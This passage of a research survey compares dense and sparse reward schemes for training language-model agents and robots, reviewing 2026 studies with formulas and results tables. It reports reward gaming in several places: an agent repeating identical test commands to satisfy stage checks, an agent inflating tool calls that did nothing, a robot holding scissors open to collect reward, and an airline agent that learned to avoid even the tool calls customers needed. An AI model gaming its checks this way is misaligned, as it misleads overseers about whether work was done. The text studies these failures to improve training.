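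On harder tasks, a model may never earn partial credit for tests. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) examined 48 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with hidden tests that check each repair. For two thirds of the bugs, only one hidden test fails before the repair, so rewarding the share of failing tests that the repair fixes is the same as rewarding the outcome. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and never got a failing test to pass.

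### Why attempts have to differ

Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls on behalf of its users, and Shi at the University of Washington. They explain the SWE-bench result by pointing out that, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, a step reward can help only if those attempts differ on it. Suppose an attempt's total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is the score for its steps and β is the weight of that score. Within a group of attempts, the variance of the total is

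Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and only β² Var(Φ) remains. For example, if four failed attempts pass none, none, half and half of the tests, GRPO can reinforce the last two. In the SWE-bench experiment, Φ was zero for every attempt, so the partial credit would have had no effect on training. A developer can check for this by making a few attempts with the untrained model.

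But variance only guarantees that the step reward will change the policy, possibly for the worse. The PRM that gave 146 points for empty steps produced plenty of variance. Li and Shi therefore add that a progress score should rise as the agent gets closer to solving the task. They tested such a score on algebra theorems in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step of a proof. The agent earned credit whenever the number of goals left to prove fell. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 for outcome rewards. Final success was 100% with either reward, excluding one outcome-reward run that broke down, so the step reward sped up learning but didn't improve the final result.

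Step rewards also can't reinforce something the agent never tries. In one of Li and Shi's tasks, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. No method based on rewards alone ever solved this task, because the agent never read the access file. After one demonstration, it succeeded every time on new versions of the task. This resembles the base-model barrier, except that a step reward didn't help here because the agent never took the rewarded step.

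### Penalties for harmful actions

Li and Shi argue that a computer can recognise a bad action more easily than progress. A fixed rule can detect that an agent has deleted files or repeated a request that someone has just refused. They keep the outcome reward and penalise each action that breaks a rule. An agent that only sometimes breaks a rule will then receive varying rewards, even if it never solves the task.

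Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where agents do practical computing tasks by typing commands. They ran the training five times with outcome rewards alone and five times with penalties added. The agent broke the rules 3.71 times per episode without penalties and 0.66 times with them. It didn't avoid violations by doing nothing, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode with penalties and about four without. Success rates were 12.2% without penalties and 9.7% with them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With success this low, the experiment can't show whether penalties would hold back a more capable agent.

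Penalties fail on their own. In another theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi penalised a 30-billion-parameter model for every proof step that the checker rejected and gave it no reward for finishing. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs because the model could avoid penalties by attempting nothing. Adding credit for progress rescued only one of three runs.

Rules that work well on one kind of task can do harm on another. Li and Shi successfully trained agents on file tasks with general rules, such as reading a file before changing it. They then used similar rules to train an agent on airline conversations from Tau-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent soon learned to avoid all risky tool calls, even those it needed to help the customer. Rules based on the airline's policies prevented this but did no better on average than outcome rewards alone.

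Penalties can leave an agent more freedom than rewards for prescribed steps do. A ban on deleting files doesn't restrict the order of the work, but a rule about reading before writing fixes part of that order. Li and Shi tested some of their agents on new tasks of the same types, with the same rules, but not on tasks that need a different sequence of subgoals.

### Stages that an agent can fake

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) also combines outcome rewards with penalties, but adds rewards for completing stages of a task. Agents first write a plan, for example to reproduce a bug, find its cause, repair it and check the repair. Other language models translate the plan into conditions written in Lean and decide which of the agent's actions belong to which stage. A stage passes if its conditions hold when the agent leaves it. Programs check some conditions, and a language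 model judges the others.

An action's reward depends on the final outcome, on whether its stage passed, and on whether the action itself triggered a penalty.

| Final outcome | Stage passed | Stage failed | Stage passed, action penalised | Stage failed, action penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Failure | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

Without a penalty, any action in a successful attempt earns more than any action in a failed one. The stage rewards and penalties apply only if all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed. For tasks in between, where outcomes vary more, the trainer uses only the outcome reward.

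Wang and colleagues expected agents to look for ways around the stage conditions. If a condition requires the agent to try a repair and test it several times, the agent could run the same test command repeatedly without changing the program, and the language model might count this as several attempts. The penalties therefore cover the third identical command in a row, commands repeated within a stage when nothing has changed, commands that do nothing, and commands that only print fixed text.

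This precaution was necessary. Without the penalties, the agent issued 66.8% more repeated commands than it had before training and solved 49.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues checked by people. With the penalties, it solved 56.0% and almost never repeated commands in this way. The untrained model solved 44.0%, so training with stage rewards helped even when the agent was gaming them.

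Stage rewards also did better than outcome rewards alone, though the comparison covered only 30 updates on software repair and the baseline was unstable. The agent with stage rewards improved steadily throughout, while the agent with only outcome rewards improved for 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its starting level by update 20.

Language models still write the conditions and judge many of them, so the rewards are less reliable than a proof, even with Lean. When the researchers had another model check the annotations, it found errors in about 8% of the conditions, 6% of the assignments of actions to stages, and 5% of the verdicts on stages.

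The agent writes a new plan for each problem, so the trainer doesn't impose one fixed list of steps. This is close to Ought's suggestion that a system could divide up tasks itself. However, all the plans follow a general template for the type of task, and most repairs in the test set probably suit the same template as those in training. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.6-27B on terminal tasks only, and its score on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 70.0% to 74.0%. This suggests some transfer between types of task, but terminal tasks can include software repair, and the experiment didn't include a copy trained on outcomes for comparison.

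### Practising from an expert's history

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ties its rewards much more closely to one sequence of steps. The researchers trained models to solve mathematics problems by alternating between reasoning and running code. Language models with access to a reference solution first wrote expert attempts at each problem, which the researchers then split into separate exercises. In the exercise for step 3, for instance, the model being trained receives the problem and the expert's reasoning, code and results from steps 1 and 2, and has to write step 3.

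The reward compares the text of the model's code, or of its final answer, with the expert's:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts.

The result is between 0 and 1, and the reward is zero if the step has the wrong format. The reasoning before the code doesn't affect the reward, so the model can reason in any way that leads to similar code.

Because the reward measures text similarity, it can be higher for a wrong step that looks like the expert's than for a correct one that looks different. Suppose the expert writes `print(2+3)`. If the model writes `print(3+2)`, which gives the same result, eight of its ten characters match and it earns 0.8. If it writes `print(2+2)`, which gives the wrong result, nine characters match and it earns 0.9.

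Splitting up a six-step attempt provides six exercises, and a mistake in one can't affect the next because each starts from the expert's work. After training, though, the model must continue from its own earlier steps. If the expert began a quadratic equation by listing factor pairs, the model has practised checking their sums, but when it starts by computing the discriminant instead, it has had no practice in continuing from there. A model that departs from the expert's approach in only 5% of steps will do so at least once in about 40% of ten-step attempts.

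He and colleagues partly address this mismatch. When they create the expert attempts, they randomly insert programming errors and false reports of failures such as timeouts, so the model also practises recovering from problems. But these are mostly technical faults, and a model working alone may also have to recover from its own bad plan.

The table shows accuracy on seven benchmarks after the models had imitated expert attempts, and again after reinforcement learning with the step rewards.

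| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: before step rewards | Qwen2.5-7B: after | Qwen3-4B: before step rewards | Qwen3-4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 38.3% | 40.4% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| AIME25 | 25.8% | 28.6% | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 500 MATH problems | 70.4% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 83.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.5% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 49.8% |
| AMC23 | 68.1% | 64.0% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| HMMT25 (competition mathematics) | 20.4% | 28.6% | 20.0% | 23.6% |
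| GPQA | 44.8% | 45.3% | 37.4% | 43.8% |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 14 comparisons, and the average gain across all the benchmarks was 4.9 points for the first model and 3.0 for the second. The two declines were on small tests. Although every exercise started from an expert's history, the models evidently still improved on new problems when they worked from their own histories. But He and colleagues didn't train a copy with outcome rewards from the same starting point, so the mismatch between expert histories and the models' own may still have lowered accuracy somewhat.

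Most of the tests, like the training problems, were competition mathematics, and none specifically required a different sequence of subgoals. Each training problem also had its own expert attempt, so no single sequence of steps could earn the rewards on every problem, which was also true in *ExpRL*.

### Rewards for the expected tool call

A study of customer service agents is sometimes cited as evidence that dense rewards can hurt. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on the airline tasks from Tau-Bench. Each task comes with a list of correct tool calls. Their first reward scheme gave 1 for a call that exactly matched the list, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking up information, and 0.1 for any other change to the database. It gave small penalties for errors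 and repeated calls.

They then checked how each kind of call related to success. Exact matches were much more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, but lookups were about equally common in both. In the revised version, lookups earn nothing, and database changes that aren't on the list earn −0.1. The researchers also changed how they combine these rewards with the outcome. The table shows success rates on a separate set of airline tasks.

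| Training | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| Outcome rewards | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| First version of the turn rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Revised turn rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

With the larger model, the first version did 14 points worse than outcome rewards and 4 points worse than no training. But Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate in the run with turn rewards, which leaves about four points for the rewards themselves. That run was also three times as long. An earlier run with outcome rewards and ordinary GRPO ended at 54.0% as well, so the experiment is weak evidence against dense rewards.

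The advantage of the revised rewards over outcome rewards is also uncertain. The test had 50 tasks with four attempts each, so the larger model's lead of 1.5 points amounts to three conversations out of 200. The smaller model's 66.7% is the top of the range reported for that version, which starts at 59.1%.

Modecrua and colleagues also tested their trained 4-billion-parameter model on retail and telecom conversations, without further training. These tasks involve different tools and company rules, so they should need different sequences of subgoals. The model succeeded in 77.4% of retail tasks and 32.0% of telecom tasks. This would have been a good test of whether rewarding one list of calls limits transfer, but there are no scores for the untrained model or for a copy trained on outcomes. Without them, we can't tell whether training helped or hurt on these tasks, and the low telecom score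 may only mean that telecom is harder.

*CM2* (2026) turns the intended behaviour in each turn into a list of yes-or-no criteria instead of relying on a fixed check of the outcome, and it requires evidence for each judgement. The criteria are detailed, but the trainer assigns rewards sparsely to keep training stable. Such a checklist could credit several ways of doing a task, but only if its criteria describe what the agent should achieve rather than which tool calls it should make.

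### More tool use without more skill

A step reward can make an agent take an action more often without teaching it to use the action well. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking on what they see in screenshots or by calling text-based tools. A single tool call can replace several clicks, but their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model used a tool in only 55 of 309 tasks.

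They therefore added a bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error and did more than read information. At the steps where it applied, the bonus was larger than the typical signal from the outcome reward. Within 23 updates, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the agent used a tool rose from 3% to 33%. But the agent made no lasting change from failure to success on any of the 48 tasks held out from training.

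The agent had learned to call the tools but not to use them correctly. Almost all its calls ran without an error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls and none of 16 file conversions had the intended effect. The software reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing, and the bonus relied on that report. The agent hadn't learned to use these tools properly in training either, so this isn't a failure to transfer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent needs better data, such as correct examples from a stronger model, rather than a different reward.

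Li and Shi rewarded an 8-billion-parameter agent for editing programs and running tests. Its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in the other, but it still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

Outcome rewards did no better on new desktop tasks. Fan and colleagues trained agents on 74 tasks with outcome rewards alone and tried many settings. Accuracy on the training tasks rose, in one run from 55.8% to 72.9%, but no setting improved accuracy on held-out tasks. Accuracy also didn't improve on 89 test tasks that involved a web browser or several programs at once, neither of which appeared in training. These tasks probably needed different sequences of subgoals.

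### Credit from a known answer

A trainer can also work out the value of each tool call from the correct answer, without a list of approved calls. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching through documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything so far and estimates how likely the correct answer is. A call that uncovers useful evidence raises this estimate and earns credit, even if the agent later gets the answer wrong.

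The size of the credit depends on the remaining gap, d, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for a call is

log(d before the call / d after the call).

Suppose the gap is 4 at the start, 2 after the agent opens a useful page, still 2 after a pointless search, and 1 after it opens another page. The rewards for the three calls are 0.69, 0 and 0.69. They add up to log(4/1), or about 1.39, however many pointless searches the agent makes in between.

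A search often returns only a list of links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls. If a search earns 0, opening a page earns 0.69 and the next call earns 0, the search gets about 0.23. Averaging removes some protection against padding, because the total no longer depends only on the start and end of the attempt. The trainer adds the averaged credit to the outcome reward at a lower weight.

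This is close to the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, with the frozen model as the prover. But the frozen model only has to recognise that the evidence supports the answer, not finish the task, so an agent can get credit for a search strategy that the frozen model would never have used.

Tao and colleagues trained all the agents on questions about a fixed collection of documents. They tested the agents on BrowseComp-Plus, which also uses a fixed collection, and on three benchmarks that require searching the open web. The last column for each model is the average over the three open-web benchmarks.

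| Training | 4B model: fixed collection | 4B model: open web | 30B model: fixed collection | 30B model: open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 19.5% |
| Outcome rewards (GRPO) | 30.0% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| GiGRPO | 27.7% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 28.6% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% | 36.6% |

GiGRPO also uses outcomes to credit single steps, by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same situation. It did worse than ordinary GRPO here, perhaps because two searches rarely pass through exactly the same situation.

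TRACE beat outcome rewards by about 6 points on the fixed collection and by 4 to 5.5 points on the open web, so most of its advantage carried over. This is one of the better comparisons of transfer for agents, because the models, training questions and tools were the same for both rewards. But the models trained with TRACE were also better at familiar questions, so part of their lead on the open web may reflect better learning in training rather than better transfer.

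The turn credit also needed careful tuning. With the 4-billion-parameter model, spreading credit over too many later calls reduced accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 28.9%, slightly lower than with outcome rewards alone.

The open-web tests used different documents and a different search engine from training, and one benchmark was in Chinese. But the agents could still work through the questions as they had in training, by searching, opening pages and finding passages. Because the tests didn't require a new sequence of subgoals, they can't show whether TRACE would help or hurt an agent that needed one.

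## Robots and simulated control: dense rewards that helped and rewards that overfitted

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so robot trainers can often measure progress directly instead of using a model to estimate it. In two studies from 2026, dense rewards made robots learn faster or more steadily, and one study tested the robots in altered scenes. In other research, designers adjusted dense rewards until the rewards suited one learning algorithm, or wrote rewards that a robot could collect without doing the task.

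### Reaching, placing and leaving

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot's movements. Developers usually train it on demonstrations first and may then use reinforcement learning. Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) warn in *SA-VLA* that this reinforcement learning often makes a model worse at coping with a moved camera or a cluttered scene. They partly blame sparse rewards, which let the model rely on visual cues that happen to accompany success in a few familiar scenes.

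Their dense reward divides each task into three phases. The robot earns reward for moving its gripper towards the object (Reach), moving the object towards its destination (Place), and moving the gripper away after letting go (Leave). The software infers the current phase from the gripper and the objects' positions, so the phases have no fixed timetable. In the first two phases, each step earns

0.3 × (distance before the step − distance after the step),

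where the distance is a fraction of its value at the start of the phase. If the gripper starts 40 cm from a bowl and moves to 30 cm, it earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.075. It loses the same amount if it moves back, so it cannot profit from going in circles as the simulated bicycle did.

Pan and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-PLUS, which changes the camera position or starting state in those tasks. In the few-shot experiment, the robot practised in altered scenes, with only three trajectories for each of 60 combinations of task and change. The table shows success rates in altered scenes. Most of the models receive extra input about the three-dimensional layout, and the best one also uses an exploration method that depends on it.

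| Model | Reinforcement learning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Without layout input | None | 81.00% |
| With layout input | None | 83.25% |
| With layout input | Sparse rewards | 77.50% |
| With layout input | Dense rewards | 83.00% |
| With layout input | Dense rewards and layout-based exploration | 83.75% |

Dense rewards beat sparse rewards by 5.5 points, or about 22 of 400 test episodes. But the model with dense rewards did no better than the same model without reinforcement learning. The dense rewards seem to have kept reinforcement learning from making the model worse, rather than taught the robot anything new about altered scenes. Each setting had only two training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

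The few-shot test scenes were also very similar to the training scenes, with the same tasks and the same kinds of change. A zero-shot comparison, in which the robot did not practise on altered scenes, is more relevant to transfer. Dense rewards again led to faster and steadier learning in that comparison, which is evidence against the idea that step rewards generally make a policy brittle. However, a new camera angle doesn't change the order of the steps, so a robot that reaches, places and leaves in the same order can still succeed.

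### Step rewards from earlier successes

Pan and colleagues had to choose the phases themselves. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) instead derives step rewards from the robot's own successes and failures. Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards would be hard to use on a physical robot, because they require many completions from the same point and nobody can return the robot to an exact earlier state at will.

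The reward for an action in a given state at a given step is

outcome reward + λ × log(share of successful attempts containing it / share of failed attempts containing it),

where λ sets the weight of the bonus and the logarithm is limited to the range from −β to β. If a movement occurs in 30% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1. Real states almost never repeat exactly, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish successful from failed attempts and compute the ratio from its predictions. They keep updating the classifier as the robot makes new attempts.

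They prove that any policy that is best under this reward is also best under the outcome reward, provided that an action in a given state always has the same result. The proof works backwards from the last step. If a move makes success impossible in the time left, no successful attempt can have contained it at that step, so the bonuses for that step and every later one are the minimum, −λβ. A move that keeps success possible earns at least this minimum and can still lead to the outcome reward of 1. With n steps left, the best continuation after the good move is therefore worth at least 1 − nλβ, while every continuation after the bad move is worth −nλβ. If results are partly random, a reckless move that once succeeded by luck can earn a bonus, and the proof no longer applies.

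The theorem doesn't guarantee that every successful policy remains best. Suppose a robot can carry a cup around either side of a kettle. The left route appears in 80% of earlier successes and 40% of failures, and the right route in 20% of successes and 60% of failures. Moves along the left route earn about 0.69λ, and moves along the right route earn about −1.10λ. Training therefore favours the left route, even though both might work every time once the robot has mastered them. A robot that has stopped using the right route could fail when something blocks the left. A potential-based bonus would leave the two routes tied.

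The method sped up learning. Tsao and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, on four simulated tasks that it initially completed 10% to 30% of the time. With the method, the model reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as with outcome rewards alone. On a real robot arm, success passed 80% on all three tasks: putting corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. Training with outcome rewards alone brought no improvement on the first two. These experiments measured success on the tasks the robots were practising, so they are evidence of faster learning but not of better transfer.

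### Dense feedback without prescribed steps

Some robot researchers had already found a way to avoid shaped rewards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) trained a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects using only a binary reward. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reused these tasks, with a reward of 0 when the object was within 5 cm of its target and −1 otherwise. An arm that never reaches the target gets −1 at every step and learns little. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the tasks.

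Hindsight Experience Replay changes the goal after an attempt. If a robot arm was meant to push a block to point A but the block stopped at point B, the trainer also stores the attempt with B as its goal and recomputes the rewards, so the failure becomes a successful example of reaching B. The policy receives the goal as part of its input, so it can learn to reach A from many such examples. It gets frequent feedback without anyone specifying which steps to take. The pick-and-place policy worked on a physical robot without further training.

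*Hindsight Experience Replay* also tested rewards shaped by the object's distance from the goal, which did worse than the binary reward. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) warns more generally that shaped rewards are hard to design for complex tasks and may bias the policy towards worse behaviour.

Pan and colleagues also rewarded changes in distance and got better results, but their robot had already learned from demonstrations. Their reward included the gripper's distance from the object as well, which matters because an untrained arm gets no useful signal from the object's distance to the goal until it touches the object.

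### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Most designers develop a dense reward by trying one, watching what the agent learns, and adjusting the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues also wanted to know whether such a reward still works with a different learning algorithm.

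Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After removing some obviously wrong functions, they had 5,196 left to compare.

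They trained agents with four learning algorithms and varied the learning rate and the discount factor. When they changed either one, some reward functions went from high true scores to low ones, and changing the algorithm could also reduce performance significantly. The rankings of the reward functions were largely uncorrelated across learning setups, so a designer who picked the best function for one setup would have had little reason to expect it to do well in another.

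Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this world. 68% overfitted the reward to their chosen algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, but a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time.

For example, suppose a designer gives 1 point for a step without hunger, 0.8 for a hungry step without thirst, and 0 for a hungry and thirsty step, and that food and water are six steps apart. An agent that eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water and returns collects about 10 points for eating, nothing on the way to the water, and at most 4.8 on the way back, or about 0.67 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.72 per step, so the best policy is never to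 eat, even though the designer made eating worth the most.

The two problems affect transfer differently. A reward that favours drinking over eating gives the agent the wrong goal even on the training task. A reward that suits only one algorithm may still produce a good policy with that algorithm, and the experiment gives no evidence that this policy would fail on a new task. The overfitting matters when a developer reuses the reward with another algorithm or uses it to compare algorithms.

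### Tuned rewards for driving

Designing rewards by trial and error is also common in research on self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and asked some of the researchers how they had designed their rewards. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted the rewards until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues warn that such a reward may work only under the conditions of those trials, including the algorithm and the length of training.

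At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits can be wrong in unusual situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In one racing game, the researchers noted that their car took poor lines partly because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

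Knox and colleagues also calculated how nine of the rewards would score a crash. Seven gave a higher total to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays safely parked. This is a fault in the goal these rewards define, so it would remain even if the car never left its training roads.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. Eureka has a language model write several reward functions as code, trains a policy with each, and revises the best one. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted faulty rewards from Eureka and a newer system, URDP, across 20 tasks for simulated robot hands.

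| System | Robot could game the reward | Reward gave no useful learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 10.4% | 21.2% |
| URDP | 4.7% | 12.6% |

In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, and the robot learned to hold them slightly open and collect that reward indefinitely. In another task, a reward for how fast a pot was rising gave such an erratic signal that the robot learned nothing. The counts cover the rewards the systems generated, and a search like Eureka's would discard many of the bad ones before it finished.

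As a remedy, Yang and colleagues varied the weights of reward components on 14 tasks and used the results to estimate which components affect success. They then required a language model to follow these estimates when writing rewards for six other tasks. Policies trained with these rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 9% when the rewards relied on the language model's own guesses about which components affect success. Knowledge of what counts as progress can evidently carry over to new tasks. But each policy was trained from scratch on its own task, so the experiment doesn't show that the policies transfer.

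Even a high score can be misleading. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested policies trained with rewards from several such systems. On a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two reviewers judged all nine policies' movements unnatural. Simple hand-written policies scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. These are cases of reward hacking on the training task, and flaws in the benchmarks' own rewards are partly responsible.

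### Whether progress still means progress

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) helps explain the mixed results. Designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and a reward that works in those may produce the wrong behaviour elsewhere, such as on a new type of terrain. The paper proposes that an agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and act cautiously in situations the designer may not have considered.

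The rewards in *SA-VLA* measure progress that the robot still has to make in the test scenes. Moving the camera changes the image but not the distance between the gripper and the bowl. Staying in lane is useful on an empty road but harmful when the car needs to swerve. Holding scissors slightly open wasn't real progress even in training. A dense reward therefore seems most likely to help transfer if it tracks physical progress that the new task also requires. This explanation comes from comparing very different studies, and it doesn't explain why some rewards stopped working when Booth and colleagues changed only the learning algorithm.

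A harder test would put the bowl behind a closed cabinet door. The robot would have to pull the door open first, which moves the gripper away from the bowl. If it trained on such scenes, it would lose Reach reward as the gripper moved away and regain it as the gripper returned, so it could still learn to open the door. But a robot that trained only with the bowl in the open may have learned to head straight for it, and would run into the door. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their three phases may need adapting for soft objects and for tasks that require prolonged contact.
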